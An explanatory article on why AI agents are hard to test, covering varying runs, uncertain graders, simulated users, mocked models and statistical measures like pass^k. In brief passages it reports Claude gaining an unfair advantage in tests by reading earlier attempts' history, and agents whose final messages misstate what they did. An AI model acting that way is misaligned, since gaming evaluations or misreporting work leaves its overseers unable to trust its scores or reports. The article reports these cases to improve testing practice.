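# Why AI agents are hard to test: varying behaviour, uncertain answer keys and misleading demonstrations

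## How software is tested, and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run in a loop in which it chooses actions, uses tools and sees the results. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and answer customers. Before giving an agent such work, a company needs to know how often the agent does it correctly. The established way to test software is to run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. This method only partly carries over to agents. An agent can act differently each time it gets the same task, people often disagree about the correct result of open-ended work or record it wrongly, and a successful demonstration is weak evidence of how often the agent fails.

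### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot act or remember anything from one call to the next (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*). The harness, the software around the model, handles the rest by running the loop, passing on tool calls and managing what the model sees. A tool is an ordinary program that the model can ask the harness to run, such as a database query or a web search. The environment is everything the agent acts on during a task, including files, databases, websites and users.

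*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop whose agent handles returns. It is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. In a simplified version of one task, a customer named Mei Davis asks to return a water bottle. The harness gives the model this message, the shop's returns policy and a list of tools. The model responds with a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the text: one stainless steel bottle, price 54.04. The model receives the longer text and generates a message asking the customer to confirm the return. After the customer agrees, the model calls the tool that files the return, which updates the database, and then generates a closing message.

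That is one run, an attempt by an agent at a task. The full record of a run is its trajectory. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes each step of a trajectory as containing the agent's reasoning, its reply or proposed action, the action it took and what the environment sent back. The shop's trajectory is short, but agents fixing problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps.

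An agent's final message can be wrong about what the agent has done. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The test should check whether the airline's database contains the reservation. The guide also notes that testing an agent means testing the model together with its harness (the software that runs it as an agent), so the score can't be credited to the model alone.

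### The parts of a test

Cem Kaner, who has long taught software testing, recalls in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that he first learned to think of a test as a comparison between the program's result and an expected result. On this account a test has an input, a program, an expected result and a verdict. Suppose the shop had no agent, only a small function that takes an item's price and delivery status and returns the amount to refund. A programmer can test it in one line:

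```
assert refund_due(price=54.04, status="delivered") == 54.04
```

The program is `refund_due`, the input is inside the brackets, and the expected result follows the double equals sign. `assert` does nothing if the program's result matches the expected one and raises an error if it doesn't. The line runs in a fraction of a second, so programmers can repeat it after every change to the code, which they call regression testing.

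Nobody can write that assertion for the whole agent, because its input is a conversation that has not happened yet and its result includes everything it tells the customer along the way. Parts of the agent can still be tested this way. The refund function could be one of its tools, and the same assertion would check it. In *τ-bench*, every database tool is an ordinary function that gives the same result each time. But the assertion does not check whether the agent calls the tool for the right order, at the right moment, and after the customer has agreed.

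The one-line test assumes that the same input always gives the same output, that somebody knows the right output, that a test that has passed will keep passing until somebody changes the code, and that the tested inputs resemble the ones real users will send. Ordinary software violates each of these assumptions from time to time, and testers have had decades to name the problems and find workarounds. The refund agent violates them more often, and usually together, so some of the old workarounds no longer work.

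### The same input gives the same output

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, by Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014), was the first extensive study of such tests. It reported that flaky tests caused about 73,000 of the 1.6 million test failures at Google on an average day, or 4.56%. The researchers also examined 201 repairs to flaky tests in 51 open-source projects and identified the cause in 161. In 74 of those, the test had not waited properly for something else to finish, such as a server starting up. Random numbers were the cause in only four.

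When a test of ordinary software sometimes passes and sometimes fails, the cause is therefore usually something a programmer can fix. The fault is most often in the test, but about a quarter of the fixes changed the program itself, and nearly all of those removed a real bug.

The refund agent's behaviour varies even when nothing is broken. Models usually pick each next word partly at random, and some variation has other causes. The agent might look up the order at once in one run, and in another ask for an order number first or mention an exchange that the customer had not considered. Many of these paths end in the same refund, but some do not. Wiedmann and colleagues ran an agent five times on each of four scientific tasks under each of 432 combinations of settings. For 42% of the pairings of task and settings, some of the five runs finished and others did not. The share ranged from 18%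 on a set of astronomy questions to 72% on predicting how RNA molecules fold. The tight time limits of 5 to 20 minutes probably raised these figures, but the settings were identical across the five runs.

At the time of the 2014 study, Google reran a failing test ten times and labelled it flaky if it passed even once. That makes sense if the failures are noise from a badly written test. But if an agent refunded the right item in only one attempt out of ten, the same rule would treat the other nine attempts as noise, even though each one gave a customer the wrong refund.

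### Somebody knows the right output

A test oracle is whatever determines whether an observed result is correct. In the refund function's test, the oracle is a comparison with the number 54.04. The 2015 survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and it predates language models by decades. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right output is too hard in practice. One example is a program that computes an answer nobody yet knows. One remedy from that period was to write a second program independently and compare their outputs.

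Barr and colleagues set out the problem in terms that are also useful for agents. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour; an unsound one gives false passes. It is complete if it accepts all correct behaviour; an incomplete one gives false fails. They write that the ground truth, a perfect oracle that always gives the right answer, "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases". Testers therefore use partial substitutes, such as a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or the rule that a program should not crash. When none of these is adequate, a person has to judge.

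In agent testing, the oracle is usually called a grader, and it can be a program, a person or another model. Anthropic describes an example test for an agent that handles a refund for a frustrated customer. A program checks that the ticket is closed, the refund went through and was no more than 100 dollars, the agent verified the customer's identity, and the conversation took no more than ten turns. A second language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. Sensible people could disagree about the empathy, so that check has a weak truth baseline, which is a standard of correctness that is missing, disputed or often wrong.

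Yao and colleagues instead narrowed each task until only one outcome could be right. In the full version of the water bottle task, the customer also wants to swap a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Shop policy allows only one return or exchange per order. The customer's instructions are to choose whichever option saves the most money and to ask for both amounts, so the correct final database contains one return and no exchange, and the agent's messages must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction, watched an agent attempt the task, and rewrote the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones where the agent rarely or never succeeded.

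Even this careful check can wrongly pass or fail an agent. An agent that files the return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy, but it still passes because the final database matches the expected result. Anthropic reports the opposite error on a successor benchmark, τ²-bench, where the grader failed Claude Opus 4.5 on a run in which it found and used a loophole in an airline's policy to get the customer a better result.

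### A passed test stays passed

If the refund function passed its tests yesterday and nobody has changed the code, it should pass today. Most programs also depend on code that other people maintain and change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that in traditional software these changes have version numbers, and developers test them and decide when to adopt them.

The shop, by contrast, probably rents its agent's model from a provider and reaches it over the internet. The provider can alter the model, its safety filters, its hidden instructions or the routing of requests without changing the name the shop uses. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine providers disclose about such changes. All nine offered dated or versioned names. Five documented how to pin a fixed snapshot of a model, and two published a list of which snapshot each general name currently referred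 to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024 for several successive versions of its model.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next pieces of text. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers flagged only large, abrupt shifts. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The average across the sample was a little under one change per endpoint per year. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a shift in probabilities need not make an agent worse at refunds. But a test result can stop being valid without the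 shop being told. Two of the providers the researchers contacted declined to give details, and one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

In a better-known example, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* cites this as drift without a new version, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study behind the figures compared openly different versions.

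The shop's own changes can also invalidate its earlier test results. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, notes that a change to prompts, models or interfaces can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted. A programmer who edits the refund function can trace which other code depends on it, but the effects of adding a sentence about late deliveries to the agent's instructions can't be traced that way. The shop can only find out whether the new sentence changed how the agent handles water bottles by testing water bottles again.

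### The tested inputs resemble real ones

The refund function takes a price and a delivery status. A tester can try a delivered item, an undelivered one and a price of zero, and have good reason to think that the function will handle other prices the same way. Real users still surprise programmers, but the function limits what they can send.

Customers can write anything to the agent, and each of their messages depends on its previous reply. A tester therefore cannot replay an old conversation, because once the agent answers differently, the customer's next message stops making sense. The usual solution is to have a second language model play the customer. Yao and colleagues did this for all 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in their benchmark.

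Using simulated users creates its own problems. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes simulated users that leak information, invent facts about the situation or stop early, any of which changes the agent's task even if the score stays the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers of *τ-bench* with people, kept the agent and the scoring fixed, and found that the people behaved differently from the simulated customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) used the same benchmark and concluded that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones. A shop whose agent does well with customers played by a language model therefore still doesn't know whether the agent will do as well with people who mistype their order numbers and change their minds halfway. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match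 real usage.

### Three views of how to test agents

People who work on these difficulties take three broad positions. Some, including Huo and colleagues, want to keep the methods of software testing but allow for legitimate variation and check the steps the agent takes as well as its final answer. Others treat testing as statistical measurement, running the agent many times to estimate its success rate with a margin of error. A third group relies on evidence from real use, arguing that only real customers, data and consequences can show whether an agent is reliable.

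## The view that ordinary software testing can be adapted to agents

People who hold this view treat an agent as a software system with one unusual component, the model. Ge and colleagues, for example, organise their survey by the stages of ordinary software development, from requirements to maintenance. On this view, engineers should keep the methods they already know and add other kinds of tests to handle the model's variability. The argument depends on how much of an agent is ordinary code, whether engineers can find the causes of its failures, and their long experience with systems whose behaviour varies.

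### How much of an agent is ordinary code

OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, has a harness of more than 196,000 lines. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) traced where model output goes in the code of OpenClaw and nine other large open-source agents. On average, only 22% of the lines depended on that output. Programmers can test the other 78% just as they would test the refund function.

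Much of the dependent code is ordinary too. When the model requests a refund, the harness has to read the request, find the tool with that name and pass on the price. Given the same request, it should do the same thing every time. Yet developers' existing tests ran only 44% of the lines of dependent code on average, from 5% in one agent to 93% in another.

Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to write tests for this code. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared. Some agent failures are therefore ordinary programming mistakes that ordinary tests can expose. HarnessTester still misses most of them. Its tests caught 43 of 250 past bugs in the agents, though the best existing tool caught only two.

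Failures that involve the model's choices can also have findable causes. Ge and colleagues report that users of Anthropic's Research agent complained that it missed readily available information. The team could not tell whether the agent was writing poor searches, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools. Once the engineers recorded each step in production, they could locate the failures and fix the causes. But Huo and colleagues, who favour this approach, note that a wrong decision at step 7 may only show at step 50, and that even the best models are only modestly accurate at identifying the step where a run went wrong.

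Engineers have long tested software whose behaviour varies between runs, such as distributed systems, in which messages between computers can arrive late or not at all. They simulate the fault they want to study, or check properties that should hold in every run. Agent testers have borrowed both methods.

### Replacing the model with prepared replies

A mock stands in for part of a program and returns answers prepared in advance. Testers commonly use one in place of a database or a payment service. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services (2026) use one in place of the model in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*. Their mock accepts the same calls as the real model but returns replies that the tester has written or copied from an earlier run. These replies arrive instantly, cost nothing and are the same every time.

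A tester could use a mock model's prepared replies to check how the refund agent's harness responds when the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, leaves out the order number, or writes the price in words. The tester can produce these mistakes whenever they are needed, whereas a real model might make them once in a thousand runs.

The mock can also hand over to the real model partway through. Kohl and colleagues used this to bring a conversation to the point they wanted to test. In simplified form, such a test of the refund agent might look like this:

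```
model.reply(tool="get_order", order="W123")
model.reply(text="Shall I return the bottle for 54.04?")
model.use_real_model()

trace = run(agent, customer=["I want to return my bottle.",
                             "Yes, please."])

expect(trace).tool_calls.to_include("file_return",
                                    item="water bottle")
```

The first two lines fix the opening of the conversation. The real model takes over after the customer agrees, and the last line checks that it files the return.

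That check relies on a trace, a structured log of the trajectory with a separate entry for each model call, tool call and memory lookup. A test can therefore ignore the agent's wording and look for a particular tool call. Kohl and colleagues point out that this makes testing in several languages easy. A request for events in Munich should lead to the same search whether the user writes in English, German or Chinese. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes the same practice, with a test that fails if the agent answers a question about the weather without searching the web.

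Kohl and colleagues arrange their tests in a pyramid, a common scheme in software engineering. Many quick tests of single parts, such as the refund function, form the bottom layer. Tests of parts working together, often with a mocked model, form the middle, and a few tests of the whole agent form the top. Each layer runs only if the one below has passed, so a broken refund function stops the process before anybody pays for a model call.

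They applied the approach in several projects and describe two of the agents, one that answers drivers' questions about their cars and one that helps engineers find the causes of faults in cloud services. The driver agent's tests covered 96% of its code, but that code had only 136 statements, and running a statement does not prove that it works. The authors report that they found causes faster and could automate more of their testing. They call their evaluation qualitative and say that only a large comparison of development with and without such tests could measure the benefit.

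### Checking the database

A trace shows that the agent called the refund tool, but the call may have failed. Checking the final database, as *τ-bench* does, would reveal the failure. Anthropic generally recommends this kind of check because it lets the agent reach the result in its own way.

But an agent can leave the database correct without ever asking the customer to confirm, so the two kinds of check complement each other. The database check verifies the refund, and a trace check can require that the customer agreed before the agent made the call that filed the return.

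### Metamorphic tests

Both checks need somebody to have worked out the right refund. Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, avoids this by comparing the results of related inputs. It uses metamorphic relations, which are rules for how outputs must be related when their inputs are related in a given way. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives the example that squaring a number and squaring its negative should give the same answer, whatever that answer is.

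For the refund agent, one relation is that a reworded request should lead to the same refund. A tester can take hundreds of old requests, have a program reword them, and compare the amounts without looking up any prices. The test can't detect an error that affects both requests equally, so an agent that wrongly refunds 41.64 both times will pass.

Terragni's group tried the method on language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). They collected 191 relations from earlier work, implemented 36, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2. On average 18% of the tests failed, and up to 80% failed for some relations. They examined 937 failures by hand and judged only about 62% to be real faults. The others had causes such as a rewording that changed the meaning, or two different answers that were both acceptable.

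These were single models answering questions, and Terragni names agents as a subject for future work. Refund amounts are easier to compare than sentences, which should remove some of the false alarms, but variation between runs adds others. If the agent gets a refund right in 95% of runs, two runs on exactly the same request will disagree almost one time in ten, so a single mismatch after rewording proves little. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report with accompanying software, proposes counting how often a relation fails in the old and new versions of an agent, and treating a clear rise as a sign that the agent has got worse.

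### Mutation tests

A set of tests can pass because the program works or because the tests are weak. Mutation testing distinguishes the two by planting small faults in the program, called mutants, and counting how many make a test fail. Xiong and colleagues did this to the model-dependent code of their ten agents. The developers' tests ran 44% of the lines but caught an average of only 34% of the planted faults.

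An agent's behaviour also depends on things that aren't code, so Bhardwaj extends mutation testing to them. His mutations delete an instruction from the prompt, remove a tool, swap in a weaker model or cut off part of the text the model receives. A tester could delete the sentence telling the refund agent to ask the customer before it files a return. If every test still passes, either no test checks for the customer's agreement or the model asks without being told.

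An agent's behaviour varies between runs even when the agent is unchanged, so one failed run after a mutation is not enough to count the fault as caught. Bhardwaj counts a fault as caught if the overall verdict changes, if the success rate changes by at least a set minimum and by more than chance would explain, or if some other feature of the runs clearly shifts. This requires many runs per fault, which takes much more computation than mutation testing of ordinary code.

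### AgentAssay's rule for calling a regression

A regression is a change that makes software worse. When ordinary software fails a test it used to pass, programmers usually assume one. An agent may fail by bad luck, so Bhardwaj compares repeated runs of the old and new versions. The tester chooses the smallest drop in success rate that matters, written δ, and the acceptable risks of a false alarm (α) and of a missed regression (β). The comparison then has three possible verdicts:

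- **Fail**, if the observed drop is at least δ and a drop that large would occur by chance with a probability below α.
- **Pass**, if the drop could easily be chance and there were enough runs to detect a drop of δ with a probability of at least 1 − β.
- **Inconclusive**, in every other case.

Suppose the shop adds a sentence about late deliveries to the agent's instructions and sets δ at 10 percentage points, α at 5% and β at 10%. The agent succeeded in 93 of 100 runs before the change and 80 of 100 after it. The drop is 13 points, and one that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the new version fails. If the shop had run each version only 20 times, with 19 successes before the change and 16 after, the drop would be 15 points. But a drop that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time, and 20 runs are too few to rule out a regression, so the result would be inconclusive.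 Bhardwaj's software then leaves the decision to a person.

The third verdict is useful because it stops a team from treating a lack of evidence as a pass. But the rule returns a fail only if the observed drop is at least 10 points, so it will miss a true drop of exactly 10 points about half the time. According to the report's theorem, it should catch such a drop at least 90% of the time with these settings. The rule also returns inconclusive for a two-point drop that is clearly not due to chance, and further runs won't change that.

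To save money, AgentAssay can also stop testing early. If an agent should succeed, say, 90% of the time, AgentAssay keeps a running score to test that rate against 80%. Each success lowers the score a little, and each failure raises it about six times as much. Testing ends when the score crosses an upper or lower limit. With the risks set as above, 20 successes in a row are enough for the agent to pass.

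Bhardwaj evaluated the system with 7,605 runs, costing $227 in total, on five models and three kinds of task: online shopping, customer support and writing code. He reports that early stopping cut the number of runs by 78%, from 100 to 22. But the success rate stayed at 100% throughout that comparison, so the saving shows only how quickly the method passes an agent that never fails. Bhardwaj was still preparing tests with deliberately introduced regressions.

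The report's other main result is that "behavioral fingerprinting" detected 86% of changes, while comparing success rates detected none. A fingerprint summarises a run in 14 numbers, such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how much it wrote. A changed fingerprint can reveal that an agent now behaves differently, which may be worth investigating, but it doesn't show that the agent has got worse. An agent that starts asking for the order number first will have a different fingerprint, though its customers may be no worse off. The report also claims that its full system saves 100% of the cost by analysing old traces, yet it acknowledges elsewhere that nobody can check a new version for regressions without running it. AgentAssay is a detailed proposal for regression testing, but its experiments have not yet shown that it catches regressions.

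### Anthropic's account of its practice

Anthropic's guide describes how the company combines several of these methods. It separates tests of new abilities, which an agent should mostly fail at first, from regression tests, which it should pass nearly every time. Tasks that the agent masters can move from the first set to the second. Anthropic began by testing its programming agent, Claude Code, on narrow matters such as concise answers and file edits, and later added tests for harder ones such as overcomplicated code.

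The guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, including bug reports and complaints to customer support. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on each task. Testers should also include cases where the agent ought to do nothing. Anthropic learned from testing web search in its chatbot that using only questions that need a search can produce a model that searches for almost everything. Tests of a refund agent should likewise include customers who don't qualify for a refund.

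Anthropic's guide advises testers to start each run from a clean environment. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts. The guide also advises reading the trajectories, because testers can't tell from a score alone whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected good work. This advice draws on experience with the company's own products and its customers' agents. The guide does not compare teams that followed the advice with teams that didn't.

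### Prepared replies remove the part that varies

Andrew Donheiser of the software company Red Hat objects in *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) that tests with a mocked model "test your scaffolding, not your agent". He imagines an update that passes every such test but makes the agent search the web whenever a user types "Hello". The tests miss the mistake because the code is correct and the mock replaced the model's decision to search. Kohl and colleagues concede part of this, warning that a test that mocks every part shows little about how the parts work together.

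On this view, developers can test an agent's code with a mock, which returns prepared replies in place of the model's, and test the agent's decisions with the real model. Donheiser proposes a list of fixed requests, each with the tools the agent should call. For "Hello", it should call none. The mock tests run after every change to the code. The list runs every night against the real agent, with eight attempts at each request and a required success rate of, for example, 85%.

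This answers the objection in principle, but eight attempts is a small sample. An agent that picks the right tool only 75% of the time would pass on more than a third of nights, and one that picks it 90% of the time would fail on almost a fifth. Once the real model is part of the test, the tester has to decide how many runs are enough. People who see testing as statistical measurement start from this question.

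### Checks on the path punish valid alternatives

Anthropic warns against tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls. It found them "too rigid" because agents regularly find valid approaches that the testers hadn't expected. A refund agent might look up either the customer or the order first, and a test that requires one sequence would wrongly fail an agent that used the other.

Defenders of trace checks reply that some failures show up only in the trace, which Huo and colleagues give as a main reason for basing tests on trajectories. The two sides disagree less in practice than this suggests. Even Anthropic's example of a refund test requires the agent to call the tool that verifies the customer's identity. Most of the checks that Kohl and colleagues print test only whether a call occurred, regardless of its position in the sequence. They do enforce an order for the cloud agent, which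 must look at how a system is built before it reads the error logs, because different services produce similar errors.

A sensible test checks only the steps that the shop would also require of a human employee. The shop would require staff to get the customer's agreement before filing a return, but wouldn't care which screen they opened first. The refund agent's written policy contains most of these requirements. Open-ended work such as research may have no such policy, and Huo and colleagues list how to define an acceptable trajectory among the unsolved problems.

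### Tests built from known failures miss new ones

Tests based on past complaints will be best at catching past problems. Current practice does little to correct this. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), which examined 157 open-source agent projects, found that tests for extreme inputs, deliberate attacks and failures across several tool calls "remain rare". Huo and colleagues cite a study in which only 7 to 8% of the tests in such projects covered matters such as security, speed and privacy.

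The same limit applies to ordinary software. Kohl and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote that testing can show the presence of errors but not their absence. Testers can still look for failures they don't already know about. They can use metamorphic relations to turn one old request into many new ones, and HarnessTester's automatically written tests found 88 previously unknown bugs in the code around the model.

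Bhardwaj also suggests estimating how much of an agent's behaviour has not yet appeared in tests, with a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area. If testers have observed *d* different sequences of actions, *f*₁ of them exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). Suppose 30 runs of the refund agent produce 12 different sequences, of which six occur once and three occur twice. The estimated total is 18, so by this estimate about a third of the agent's sequences have yet to appear.

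That estimate covers only the requests the testers sent. If none of them involved a customer returning a gift, the estimate does not show how the agent would handle one. Huo and colleagues note that there is still no accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough, and that developers rely on their own judgement.

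## The view that testing an agent is statistical measurement

People who hold this view treat a test result as an estimate of the probability that an agent will succeed at a given kind of task. If a refund agent passes 70 of 100 tests, its estimated success rate on tasks of that kind is 70%, but its true rate may be higher or lower. Without a margin of error, nobody can tell whether another agent that passes 74 is better or was luckier.

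In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, criticises AI developers for usually printing the highest score in bold without checking whether its lead could be due to chance. He treats a benchmark as an experiment and applies the methods other sciences use to plan and analyse experiments. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) introduced pass^k, a measure of how consistently an agent succeeds.

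### The margin of error of a pass rate

Miller imagines that a benchmark's tasks are a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The agent's true success rate, *p*, is its average over the whole supply. Each task in the sample scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The variance of one score, its average squared distance from *p*, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

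standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a pass rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the margin of error is 9 points either way, which gives a range of 61% to 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

When an agent passes every task, the formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero, so testers need a different calculation to put an upper bound on its failure rate.

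### Ten runs of one task are not ten tasks

A shop with 100 test tasks might run each one ten times and enter 1,000 as the sample size in the formula. The margin of error would appear to fall from 9 points to 2.8. But if the agent always solves the same 70 tasks and never solves the other 30, the extra runs only repeat the first results. The true margin is still 9 points, because a fresh set of 100 tasks could turn out easier or harder.

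Miller separates the variation between tasks, which differ in difficulty, from the variation between runs of the same task. With *K* runs of each task, the variance of the measured success rate is:

(variance between tasks + average variance between runs/*K*)/*n*

Reruns reduce only the variance between runs. In Miller's example, the agent's success rates on individual tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of reruns can cut it by more than two-thirds. On 100 tasks, the margin of error would fall from 9.8 percentage points with one run per task to 6.9 with four, and further runs could not bring it below about 5.7.

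Testers should therefore average the runs of each task first, then calculate the standard error from those averages. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives this advice but also includes a formula for the margin of error that counts every run as a separate task.

Results on separate tasks can be correlated too. One maths benchmark contains 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each problem gave 1.62. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error. Similarly, if a refund agent's instructions are unclear about late returns, it may fail ten tests of late returns for that same reason.

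All this assumes that the shop wants to know about tasks it hasn't tried. If it only wants to know how often the agent passes these 100 tasks, perhaps because they are its regression tests, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and rerunning them shrinks the whole margin of error.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose the old version of the refund agent passes 70 of 100 tasks and the new version passes 78. If the shop treats these as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(4.6² + 4.1²), or 6.2 points. The 95% margin of error is about 12 points, so the 8-point gain could easily be due to chance.

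But both versions attempted the same tasks. Suppose both passed 68 tasks and both failed 20. The new version passed ten tasks that the old one failed, and the old version passed two that the new one failed. Subtracting the scores task by task removes the effect of the difficulty that both versions faced, and the margin of error falls to 6.6 points. The shop can now be fairly confident that the new version is better, by somewhere between 1 and 15 points. This method needs no extra testing, and it helps whenever the two agents tend to fail on the same tasks.

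Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show what can go wrong without such calculations. Dreadnought leads on two benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon leads on a third by 2.5. Galleon's lead, on 5,000 questions, is the only one too large to plausibly be due to chance, yet someone counting wins would choose Dreadnought. Dreadnought's 3.1-point lead comes from just 164 questions.

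### How many tasks a comparison needs

Testers can also work backwards from the difference they want to detect. As with AgentAssay, they choose δ and the acceptable risks, commonly 5% for a false alarm and 20% for missing a real difference of that size. For two agents whose runs vary equally, Miller's formula for the number of tasks becomes:

*n* = 7.85 × (*D* + 2*W*/*K*)/δ²

*D* is the variance of the true gap between the agents across tasks. *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task, and *K* is the number of runs each agent makes per task. The 7.85 comes from the two accepted risks. Testers can estimate *D* and *W* from earlier results.

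Suppose again that each agent's success rates range evenly from 0 to 100%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the agents. Then *W* is 1/6 and *D* is 1/12. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 330 tasks with one run each, or 120 with five runs each. Detecting a 3-point difference with single runs takes more than 3,600 tasks.

On the same assumptions, running each of the 115 retail tasks in *τ-bench* once per agent would reliably detect only differences of 17 points or more. Five runs per task would lower that threshold to 10 points, and no number of reruns would lower it below 7.5.

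Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, after calculating that 969 would be enough to detect a 3-point difference if runs did not vary. The calculation mistakenly sets *D* at 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the answer to about 730. Agents' runs do vary, so even 1,000 tasks would often be too few to detect a 3-point difference between them.

### pass@k and pass^k

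An average does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Two refund agents could both average 80% on ten tasks. A predictable agent could do so by always solving the same eight and never the other two, and an erratic one by solving each task 80% of the time.

Two measures distinguish them. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed, each averaged over tasks. For the erratic agent, pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

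| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable agent | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic agent | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

pass@k suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can often pick out a correct attempt, so one success in five may be enough. A shop can't refund a customer five times and keep the best attempt. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k for customer service and similar work.

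If requests resemble the ten tasks, both agents fail one customer in five. The predictable agent still has an advantage, because the shop can find out which two kinds of request it fails on and send those to staff.

To estimate the two measures, testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. Yao and colleagues give these formulas, in which C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*:

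pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose three of four runs of a task succeed and *k* is 2. Of the six possible pairs of runs, three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. All six contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. Squaring the observed success rate of 75% would give 56% for pass^2, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

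In 2024, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, solved 61% of retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the average chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of solving every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%. If it had either always solved or always failed each task, pass^8 would have been 61%. It must have solved some tasks reliably and others only some of the time. Part of the variation came from the simulated customers, whose wording also changed from run to run.

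### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation expresses the contrast between the predictable and the erratic agent as one number. It is the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from differences between tasks:

intraclass correlation = variance between tasks/(variance between tasks + variance between runs)

The predictable agent has an intraclass correlation of 1 because rerunning a task never changes the result. The erratic agent's is 0 because all its variation occurs between runs of the same task. Psychologists and medical researchers have long used this statistic to check whether repeated measurements agree.

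Mustahsan and colleagues at the search company You.com applied it to agents. They ran each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use, 64 times. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search was right 6.6% of the time and had an intraclass correlation of 0.30, so about 70% of the variance came from differences between runs of the same question. GPT-5 with web search was right 44.2% of the time and had an intraclass correlation of 0.63.

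Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that a company replacing one agent with another should trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises. That rule is too strict. An agent that solves each task in 99% of runs has an intraclass correlation of 0, because no task is harder for it than any other. An agent that fails the same fifth of the tasks every time and always solves the rest has a correlation of 1. Under the rule, a company that replaced the second agent with the first should distrust the gain in accuracy. The intraclass correlation is useful for deciding how far to trust a single run, but it depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent.

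### Where the advice to run five times comes from

Wiedmann and colleagues used the intraclass correlation to compare 432 configurations of the agent on four scientific tasks. The configurations differed in what information the agent received, whether it wrote out and kept its reasoning, how firmly it was prompted to check its answer, how much time it had, and which of three model sizes it used. They ran each configuration five times on every task, for 8,640 runs in all.

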